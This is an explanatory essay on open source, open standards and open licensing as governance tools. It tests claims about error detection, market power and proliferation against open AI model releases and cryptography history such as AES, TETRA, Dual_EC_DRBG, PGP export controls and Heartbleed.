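# Open source, open standards and open licensing as tools of governance: error detection, monopoly and the spread of dangerous capabilities

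## What openness means and what is claimed for it

Open source, open standards and open licensing let outsiders use a technology on terms its owner fixes in advance, rather than through a private deal with each user. Programmers publish software under open source licences, engineers agree on open standards so that one firm's equipment works with another's, and patent owners sometimes license an invention to everyone who applies. Some people also argue for openness as a tool of governance that keeps a powerful technology safe and its owner in check. They say that outsiders find errors that insiders miss, and that nobody can abuse control over something that everyone has. Critics answer that an open release also gives dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them and cannot be undone.

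### What an owner can open

People use "open" for at least six different acts, and outsiders gain something different from each.

| What the owner opens | What outsiders can then do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, the text that programmers write | Read it, test it, copy it, change it, offer a rival version | The owner's staff, servers, data and brand |
| Weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training | Run the model on their own machines, probe it, train it further, build products on it | An account of how the model came to behave as it does |
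| Training data | Search it for bias and errors, train another model on it | The finished model, and the computing power to make one |
| A specification, the written rules for how a product must work | Build a compatible product, check other people's products against the rules | A working product, and often any say over the next version |
| A patent | Make, use and sell the invention without fear of a lawsuit | Know-how that the patent text leaves out |
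| A research method | Repeat the experiment, check the result, extend it | Trained hands, materials and equipment |

Openness has its most settled meaning in software. A program is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and pass on its source code. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) also requires the licence to let people sell the program or give it away as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty. Two more of its ten criteria forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of use, so developers who release open source code give up the ability to screen its users. Code published under a licence that forbids military use, for example, is not open source.

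AI models fit this scheme badly, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, usually without the training data or code. Users of such a model avoid the most expensive step, which is training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a user could rent hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

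The weights alone do not show how a model was trained. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code and an account of the data, auditors cannot replicate the process or work out when a bias entered it, though this argument also supports the Initiative's own, stricter standard. The first version of that standard dates from 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). It requires the complete code for training and running the system, plus enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative explains that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a finished model. Belshaw, in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, objects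 that nobody can properly study a model without that data. Both seem right, but about different purposes. Someone who wants to build a product mostly needs the weights, while someone looking for the cause of a flaw may need the data.

Companies use the word "open" loosely. Meta called Llama 2 open source although its licence barred firms with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and barred everyone from training other language models on its output. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry about "open-washing", in which a firm takes credit for openness but withholds the parts that outsiders need for real scrutiny or reuse.

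Two arrangements lie between a closed system and a public download. Under structured access, people use a system through a service the owner controls, so the owner can watch for abuse and cut users off. Under staged release, a few users get access first and everyone else later. Sending the weights to approved researchers is riskier than either, because the weights can leak. Seger and colleagues report that Meta did this with its first LLaMA model and that someone leaked the weights to the public within a week.

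### Licences, patents and standards

Open source licences come in two main families. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and BSD licences, let people do almost anything with the code, including building it into a closed product. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), add the condition that anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code under the same licence.

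The choice between a permissive and a GPL-style licence can decide who profits from software. Roger Sayle put his molecule viewer RasMol into the public domain in the 1990s because he did not want to stop other researchers from borrowing his algorithms. This left users even freer than a permissive licence would. Companies then built commercial programs largely out of his code, adopted each improvement he made, and kept their own changes private. Sayle later concluded that he should have chosen a GPL-style licence.

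Patents work differently, because the law already obliges the owner to publish the invention. For about twenty years, though, nobody else may make, use or sell it without permission, so the owner can open it by granting that permission. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license others too. A compulsory licence is one that a court or government obliges the owner to grant.

An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, either free or on fair and equal terms. The second option exists because many standards, such as those for mobile phones, cannot be implemented without using somebody's patents. Once an industry has built its factories around a standard, the owner of such a patent could demand far more than the invention was worth when engineers could still choose an alternative. Standards bodies therefore commonly ask participants to promise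 to license these patents to every applicant, for a fee, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise rarely fixes a price, so owners and manufacturers argue over what is "reasonable" in negotiations and in court. A fee per copy also makes little sense for open source software, which people may copy without telling anyone.

### Three claims

The debate over openness as a tool of governance involves three claims, about error detection, market power and proliferation. These claims are independent enough that all three could be true of the same release.

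The error-detection claim, known to programmers as Linus's law, holds that more people looking means more errors found. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2016) gives a reason why it might hold for safety in particular. A developer who overrates a system's abilities soon sees it fail, but one who overrates its safety may not find out for a long time, so outsiders who don't share the developer's optimism have more to add. Good evidence for the claim would be a case where an outsider found a serious flaw by examining what the owner had opened, and found it before an attacker did. Flaws that sat in public view for years count against the claim, as do flaws that outsiders found in closed products, since those suggest that testing from outside was enough. A long list of known bugs proves little by itself, because it could come from careful readers or careless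 authors. Flaws can also remain in use after they are fixed, since Seger and colleagues note that people who build on open source software more often than not fail to install the fixes.

The market-power claim is that access for all limits what a monopolist can do, because users can leave and rivals can copy. If it is true, new firms should enter after a release, prices should fall, and users should be able to continue with their own version (a fork) when the owner changes the terms. The claim fails where the owner opens one layer but keeps its market power through another, such as computing power, data, the brand or control of the next version. Smith and colleagues argue that dominant firms have used selective openness in this way to entrench their position while benefiting from volunteers' work. Even where openness does limit monopoly power, it may reduce invention. The economist Joseph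 Schumpeter saw monopoly profits as part of what pays for invention, so an assessment would also need to count any fall in research spending after a forced opening.

Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to people who did not have it before. The concern applies to dual-use technology, which can be used for harm as well as for protection or benefit. The claim is that releasing such technology spreads the capability and that nobody can recall it afterwards. The second part is hard to dispute for anything that people can copy. Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function. A later correction reaches only those who choose to install it, so a person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy.

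Whether the spread does harm is much more open to argument. It depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and on the offence-defence balance, which is whether the release helps attackers or defenders more. Seger and colleagues take five considerations from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can absorb and apply it, how many extra people will work on a defence once it is public, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. These considerations tend to favour openness for ordinary software, since attackers would often find the holes anyway and automatic updates can deliver patches. In 2023 Seger and colleagues tentatively judged that the case for openness would be weaker for highly capable AI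 models, because their flaws are harder to locate and repair.

The strongest evidence for the proliferation claim would be a case in which someone lacked a capability, got it from the release and used it to do harm. Evidence that the same person could have found it elsewhere, or that defenders gained more, would weaken the claim. If the feared event is rare and very large, a lack of incidents gives little reassurance, so this claim is harder to test than the other two.

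### From free software to nanotechnology

The programmer Richard Stallman announced in 1983 that he would write GNU, a complete operating system that users could copy and change. He founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985, and the first GPL followed in 1989. His argument was about liberty. The Foundation's four freedoms, which Belshaw quotes, are to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. In 1998, programmers who wanted businesses to join them adopted the label "open source" and made reliability and competition their main arguments. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, usually gets credit for the phrase.

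The Foresight Institute also provided a forum for an early proposal to apply open source practices to a technology that people feared. Bryan Bruns, a sociologist working as a consultant in Thailand, circulated a draft of *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development* in September 2000, presented it at the institute's conference that November and published it in 2001. He credited a Usenet post of January 1995 with the first suggestion of this kind. The paper concerned machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule under the control of software. Bruns reasoned that if making things became a matter of running designs, the practices of open source programmers should carry over.

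He made the familiar arguments that shared licences would keep a patent monopolist from blocking the field and that peer review would make designs more reliable. *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology* (2006), a post on the blog opendotdotdot, singled out a paragraph in which he called it "somewhat counterintuitive" that open source is safer than closed, and pointed to computer security and cryptography as precedents. His argument on proliferation depended on the premise that nobody could keep nanotechnology secret for long, in which case openness would only speed its spread. He conceded that openness might bring the technology to more people sooner, and that they could more easily strip out safety features. He proposed licences that require compliance with safety guidelines, and designs in which open programs run on top of a closed core that checks them.

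The first remedy would conflict with the rule against restricting fields of use, and a licence does little to stop somebody who already means to commit a crime. The Foresight Institute's notice *Open-Sourcing Nanotechnology* quoted a reader's remark that the safety claim "deserves further scrutiny". The claim has never been properly tested, because nobody has built the assemblers Bruns was writing about. His worry about patents has held up better, since *Open-source nanotechnology* (2013) still described a dense thicket of overlapping patents that was holding the field back.

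### Bostrom's analysis

In a 2017 report in *Global Policy*, Bostrom asked how greater openness would affect the development of AI. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting much of their latest work in public. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals because he thought they had different consequences.

He expected good effects in the short term. Code and ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so opening existing work spreads its benefits at almost no cost. Over a longer period, the loss of monopoly profits might reduce research. He weighed that against the end of patent thickets and duplicated effort, and against the motives that would remain, since researchers like to publish and a firm can give away software and sell the support. His best guess was that a single laboratory's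 decision to open up would speed progress somewhat, while a rule imposed on everyone could either speed or slow it.

The long-term doubts about openness come from the race to build the most advanced systems. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's margin shrinks. If a safety mechanism takes six months to add after the rest of the system is complete, a developer with a large enough lead can do the work and stay ahead. In a close race, a developer who does it may be overtaken by a less careful one. Safeguards that make a system slower create the same problem.

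Openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits, and a toy model in a footnote shows part of the reason. Suppose an AI needs $k$ key ideas, each arriving at rate $r$ per researcher-year. A lone researcher working for $y$ years has a probability $p = 1 - e^{-ry}$ of finding any given idea, and a group of $n$ has $q = 1 - e^{-rny}$. The group's chance of finding all of them is then $(q/p)^k$ times the individual's. With $ry = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing, and about 13,000 times as likely if five are. Secrecy favours large groups because each developer must find every idea alone, while openness leaves everyone looking for only the last idea. But openness also raises the odds that a small, unrepresentative group finds it, and if computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, those who are already rich regain the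 advantage.

He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else, and openness about goals was generally good. In his view, openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race to develop advanced AI. He considered it safer to share code and science while advanced AI is still distant than when it is close, and largely the same for data. He reasoned from assumptions, without cases or measurements, and called his conclusions tentative.

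A developer might share its work early and stop later. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits. Critics object to releases because they are permanent, and that same permanence would bind the developer, though only for what it has already released. It can still close the next version.

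## Encryption: public contests and secret algorithms

A cipher uses a key to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its designers can publish how the scrambling works or keep it secret. Both kinds of cipher have been used for decades in products that do the same job, so encryption is a good place to start testing the three claims.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist in Paris, set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. In modern terms, a cipher should stay safe when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army that loses a key can pick another, but one that loses a secret cipher has to replace every device that contains it. An enemy can also learn the cipher from a single captured device,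 even if thousands of devices share it.

A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and assume that the enemy knows the cipher, while still keeping it secret, as intelligence agencies often do. The argument for publishing also relies on the premise that nobody can prove a practical cipher secure. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all, but there may be a shortcut that the designers overlooked. People trust a cipher because many able cryptographers have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. If the cipher is secret, only people its owner approves can look.

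The people allowed to examine a secret algorithm may be very good, though. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, secretly designed a cipher named Skipjack for the Clipper chip of 1993. The government wanted phone makers to install the chip, which would encrypt calls while officials held a copy of every key. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, outsiders soon found a way to break 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling faster than by trying every key, but nobody has published a practical attack on the whole cipher. The mechanism that let officials recover the keys was weaker. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could forge the data it relied on, because only a 16-bit checksum protected that data. He found this by experimenting with the finished device, without seeing the cipher.

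### The AES competition

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) explains why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted a contest for its successor. IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA, and the government published it in 1977 without giving the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. It took academics until the early 1990s to learn that this suspicion was wrong and that the designers had strengthened DES against an attack then unknown to outsiders. The real weakness was the 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

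NIST announced the search for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in January 1997 and called for entries that September. Entrants had to publish the complete design, explain it, and agree that anyone in the world could use it without paying a royalty if it won. Fifteen designs qualified in August 1998. NIST relied heavily on the entrants and other volunteers to attack them, and the entrants had an incentive to do so because breaking a rival design removed a competitor. Cryptographers presented an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers introduced it.

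In August 1999 NIST cut the candidates to five and asked for another round of attacks on them. Nobody broke any of the five, so speed and simplicity on many kinds of hardware weighed heavily in the final choice. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the official standard in November 2001.

AES has held up against attack. The best published shortcut against the version with a 128-bit key, from 2011, reduces the work from $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{126}$, which is still far more than anyone can carry out. In 2003 the NSA approved the cipher for protecting classified information.

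However, the contest missed a weakness in how AES is often programmed. Most fast versions of Rijndael look up values in a table, and NIST judged in 2000 that the timing of these lookups would not leak information. Daniel Bernstein showed in 2005 that it does. A processor fetches recently used table entries faster than others, so encryption time depends partly on the key. Careful programming avoids the leak without changing the algorithm, but each programmer has to know about it.

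### Rainbow and SIKE

NIST opened a second contest in 2016, for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. As IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains, the digital signatures now in use depend on two mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could impersonate people on messaging services or send malicious software updates. The replacements rely on other mathematics, some much less familiar to cryptographers. NIST accepted 69 entries in the first round and eliminated most of them over the next five years.

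Rainbow was one of three signature schemes left among the finalists when Beullens published an attack on it in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. At the lowest security level, with the settings submitted for the second round, the attack recovered a secret key from its public key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. It also beat all earlier attacks at the higher levels, but was not practical there. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

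SIKE, a scheme for two parties to agree on a secret key, was still a candidate at that point. NIST had kept it as an alternate in the third round and moved it to a fourth round for further study on 5 July 2022. According to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*, its security rests on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a particular kind of map between two elliptic curves. But the two parties also publish where their secret maps send certain points. Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* combined this extra information with a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to recover the secret key.

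Castryck and Decru's program broke SIKE's lowest security level in 62 minutes on one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, an ordinary server processor, according to *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a message that a user of that name posted to NIST's public mailing list on 30 July. Two days later, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. Because Castryck and Decru had published their code, Sutherland could also offer to solve a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in front of his audience in under five minutes.

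Both attacks are good evidence of error detection, because outsiders found serious flaws in a published design before anyone depended on it. According to Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*, the SIKE attack did not affect the four algorithms NIST had already selected, which use different mathematics.

The time it took to break SIKE is less reassuring. Castryck and Decru (2023) trace SIKE back to a 2011 scheme, so its basic idea had been public for eleven years, and the theorem used to break it was older still. More cryptographers of the usual kind might not have helped much, because the attack needed someone who knew that area of geometry. A contest can't guarantee that such a person will turn up before the deadline. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining a new scheme with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare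 did this when they tested SIKE on live web connections in 2019.

### TETRA's secret algorithms

Police forces in most of the world use TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), as do many armies, railways, pipeline operators and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. Most of the specification is public, but ETSI showed the ciphers and authentication routines only to manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement. The rules that ETSI (2016) issued for TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use, still classed the cipher's specification as confidential.

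Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue wanted to examine these ciphers without signing anything. They bought a Motorola radio (on eBay, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*). *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how a bug in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on its main processor, and how a missing memory protection let them move from there to the signal processor. The ciphers sat in a sealed area of that chip, and Motorola had encrypted them with AES. The researchers cleared chosen parts of the chip's fast memory, timed how long the chip took to decrypt, and worked out the AES key from the differences. They recovered the secret ciphers through the kind of leak that Bernstein had described in an implementation of a public cipher.

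TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting anything, and the encryption depends only on those 32 bits. An attacker therefore has to try about 4.3 billion keys instead of about $10^{24}$. Meijer and colleagues did this in 52 seconds on a single NVIDIA GTX 1080, a graphics card for video games. They could recognise the right key because base stations repeat certain messages several times, and only the right key decrypts all the copies to the same text. The attack only requires listening, so it also works on old recordings. With three of these 32-bit keys from different cells or frequencies, the researchers recovered the full 80-bit key in seven minutes.

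The public learned of this in July 2023, some 28 years after ETSI standardised the system. Others had known much longer, but the organisations that bought the radios were the most likely not to know. Crypto Museum reports that one of the developers described the weakening as mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the specification. A leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006, cited in Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023), put the encryption in Italian TETRA equipment for Iran at "less than 40-bits". Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and spotted the same flaw, but did not intend to publish it.

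Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee in charge of TETRA, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that a key with 80 bits of strength could not have been exported, and that 32 bits was probably enough 25 years earlier. The first point is plausible, though it does not explain why ETSI let buyers believe they were getting 80 bits. The second is hard to accept. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 40-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 32-bit key. Midnight Blue later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum.

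Another critical flaw counts against the simple version of Linus's law. TETRA radios combine each message with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the network's time, and they accept the time from a broadcast that anybody can forge. An attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back so that it uses the same stream twice, and then work out what an earlier message contained. Meijer and colleagues point out that anyone could have found this flaw from the public part of the standard. They suspect that the secrecy of the rest put people off, and the equipment was also hard to get. Murgatroyd defended ETSI by saying that, apart from TEA1, the flaws lay in the open protocol. That isn't quite right, since Meijer and colleagues say two more of them are apparent only to someone who has the algorithms.

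No one knows whether anybody exploited these flaws. Murgatroyd said ETSI had no evidence of attacks on TETRA but conceded that an intelligence agency would not announce one.

### What publication changed at ETSI

When Midnight Blue went public, ETSI already had three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and meant to keep those secret too. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that governments had strongly recommended this. In October 2023 his committee, with users, manufacturers and governments present, agreed by full consensus to publish all seven. ETSI (2023) justified the decision by saying that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and fix flaws before widespread deployment. Three of the original four were also already on the internet by then, so secrecy no longer protected much. ETSI published the older ciphers in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2024).

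Cryptographers could then see what encryption each group of users had been getting. The table draws on *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, by Alich, Askeland and colleagues.

| Cipher | Intended users | Stated key length | Effective key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users worldwide | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European police and emergency services | 80 bits | No reduction known |
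| TEA3 | Police and emergency services outside Europe | 80 bits | No reduction known |
| TEA4 | Commercial users outside Europe, hardly used | 80 bits | 56 bits |
| TEA5 | Successor to TEA2 | 192 bits | No reduction known |
| TEA6 | Successor to TEA3 | 192 bits | 183 bits |
| TEA7 | Successor to TEA1 and TEA4 | 192 bits | 56 bits |

TEA7 dates from 2022, so ETSI was still weakening ciphers for commercial users about 25 years after TEA1. If testing a key took as long as in the TEA1 attack, one graphics card would need about 28 years to try every 56-bit key, and a thousand cards would need about ten days. Buyers can now read about this weakness before they buy.

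TEA3 looked suspicious from the start because one of its internal tables gives the same output for two different inputs, which cryptographers normally avoid. An unnamed cryptographer told Zero Day that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within six months to a year. Alich and colleagues found a second oddity. The 80-bit register that holds the key splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats after about $2^{40}$ steps instead of a possible $2^{80}$. This would allow a shortcut against roughly three-quarters of all keys if another input to the cipher had at least 32 bits, but it has 29. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025), the journal version of their work, still contains no practical attack.

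In August 2025 Midnight Blue presented a second set of findings. Their 2023 paper had suggested end-to-end encryption, an extra layer between the two people talking, as a likely defence, but warned that they could not vouch for products nobody had been able to examine. They then extracted one such product from a Sepura radio. According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), one variant cuts a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits, and an attacker without the key can insert voice messages that sound authentic to the listener.

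Networks that run TEA1 alongside the stronger ciphers use the same key for all of them, so an attacker who breaks TEA1 can read the rest. ETSI's fix for the clock flaw also did not work. ETSI replied that the end-to-end layer is not part of its standard and that an industry association had produced it. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that non-disclosure agreements had also kept outsiders from examining this layer.

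### Dual_EC_DRBG

Outsiders could not read the TETRA ciphers. Dual_EC_DRBG was a weak algorithm in a public standard, and critics described its weakness in detail six years before the authorities acted.

Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG generates these numbers from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret number $s$. At each step it outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of $sQ$, and the first coordinate of $sP$ becomes the next secret. Anyone who knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$ can guess the few missing digits of an output and recover the point $sQ$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives $d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$, whose first coordinate is the next secret, and every later number can be computed from that. Outsiders cannot compute $d$ from $P$ and $Q$, but whoever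 chose the two points could have picked $d$ first and used it to compute $P$ from $Q$.

The algorithm entered a NIST standard in 2006, as iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator* notes. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the trick in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse NIST or the NSA of anything, and could not have proved an accusation without $d$ itself. NIST left the algorithm in the standard. Many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it, because it was slow and slightly biased and the standard offered three better ones.

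RSA Security made the flawed random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a closed commercial library that many other products relied on. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) recounts a December 2013 report that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Although anyone could find the flaw by reading the standard, customers could not easily see which products used the algorithm.

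The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in September 2013 finally got NIST to act. According to them, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard (quoted in Benton Institute, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*). NIST (2013) immediately issued a strong recommendation against using the algorithm. In April 2014 NIST removed the algorithm from a draft revision, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) describe the formal revision that followed. NIST also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards.

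The technical case against Dual_EC_DRBG was the same in 2013 as in 2007. Critics had lacked evidence of intent. They had also lacked any power over the standard's text, because the NSA, which wrote the weak part, also advised NIST, which would have had to remove it. Dual_EC_DRBG had no rival designers pressing for its removal, whereas designers in the AES contest had a motive to attack each other's entries, and broken entries lost.

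Attackers can also take over a hidden weakness. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own $Q$, and in 2012 the intruders had replaced that value with theirs, which would have allowed them to decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers.

### Export controls and PGP

TEA1 was weak because governments wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading. The United States tried hardest to stop it. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. For ordinary commercial software, they could expect to get one quickly only if keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore published a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everybody else.

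The same rules applied to software that people gave away. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, together with its source code. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The first version used a cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself. The cryptographer Eli Biham quickly found serious weaknesses in it, and Zimmermann replaced it with a published Swiss cipher the following year.

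In 1993 US federal investigators began investigating whether Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had exported munitions without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages and rebuilt the program from them, so nobody had to export an electronic copy.

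The controls were also failing to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States, at least 167 of them strong. American firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. That year a federal appeals panel ruled that source code is protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products of any key length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. People who published source code only had to notify the government. In October 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design as the American encryption standard.

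The relaxation spread strong encryption more widely than PGP had. PGP was awkward to use, and only enthusiasts, dissidents and some criminals bothered with it. After 2000, manufacturers could build strong encryption into products sold worldwide, and online shops, banks and their customers gained most. In 2014 Apple and Google announced phones that would encrypt their contents by default, and in 2016 WhatsApp switched on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users.

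Police forces object mainly to these defaults, because they protect criminals who would never have installed encryption themselves. James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned in 2014 that investigators were "going dark". The harm to investigations is real but hard to measure, since nobody can count the crimes that unread messages would have solved. The FBI said for months that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The corrected figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

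Police have also found ways around encryption. In 2020, French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and by 2023 Europol had attributed more than 6,500 arrests to the operation. Criminals who use strong ciphers can therefore still be caught, although this kind of hacking takes more effort than a wiretap and will not work against every system.

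Defenders of the relaxation answer that encryption is mostly protective, so wide access helps far more potential victims than attackers. A committee of the US National Research Council had reached that conclusion in 1996, after some of its members received classified briefings. The argument gained force in late 2024, when American officials, including some at the FBI, advised people to use encrypted messaging after finding that Chinese hackers had got into the networks of several telephone companies.

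The export rules did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper tricks a browser and a website into using the short keys that the rules had required. Many websites still accepted these keys fifteen years after the government dropped the rules, because their software had never stopped supporting them.

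## OpenSSL, XZ Utils and the search for bugs in open code

Unlike the AES entries, most open source software has no rivals trying to break it. Anyone may read the code, but whether a competent person does so depends on interest, spare time and sometimes a salary.

### Linus's law

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond described how Linus Torvalds built the Linux operating system by releasing rough versions early and letting a crowd of volunteers test and repair them. Raymond originally worded Linus's law as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His longer version, which Meneely quotes in full in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly find the cause of almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

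The longer version is about problems that somebody has already noticed. If a program crashes for one user in a thousand, a large crowd of users will include several who see the crash and one who understands it. Many security flaws never cause a crash or any other symptom, because the program misbehaves only when someone sends it input that no ordinary user would send. Somebody has to go looking for a flaw like that, and having many satisfied users doesn't help much.

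The law also doesn't strictly require open source. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* points out that a closed product can have many testers too. With access to the source code, testers can also look for the cause of a problem themselves and propose a fix.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections for a large share of websites, email servers, routers and phones. Its most famous bug was in a minor feature called the heartbeat. To check that the other end of a connection is still there, a computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other end sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a single byte and claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and the server would reply with that byte and whatever lay next to it in memory.

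The attacker could repeat this as often as he liked without leaving a trace in the server's ordinary logs. The memory might contain passwords, or the private key that proves the website's identity. Because some experts doubted that anyone could get the key this way, the network company Cloudflare invited people to try on a test server, and somebody succeeded the same day.

A German doctoral student had written the feature, and one of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed and accepted it at the end of 2011. It reached users in March 2012. Just over two years later, on 7 April 2014, the project announced the flaw and a fix. Netcraft, a firm that monitors the web, counted about half a million vulnerable websites. Academics who scanned the internet estimated that between 24% and 55% of the most popular sites with encrypted connections had been open to attack.

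Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found Heartbleed independently at about the same time. Mehta read the code line by line. The Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests encryption software from the outside, without relying on the source. Heartbleed therefore only partly supports the idea that publishing source code exposes errors, even though outsiders found it.

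There is no good evidence that criminals used the bug before the announcement, but they did use it afterwards. Within days, attackers stole the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency, which had not yet fixed the bug. Most large websites installed the fix quickly, but only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, even though attackers might already have copied their keys.

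OpenSSL's users included some of the world's richest companies, but Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for the project, said that it received about $2,000 a year in donations and that only one person worked on the code full time. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later conceded that nobody had really been looking at the code. His organisation persuaded Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others to pledge more than $3 million for neglected projects, some of which paid for full-time OpenSSL developers. Dissatisfied users could also take the code and develop their own version. Within weeks the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, began a stripped-down fork called LibreSSL, and Google announced its own fork in June.

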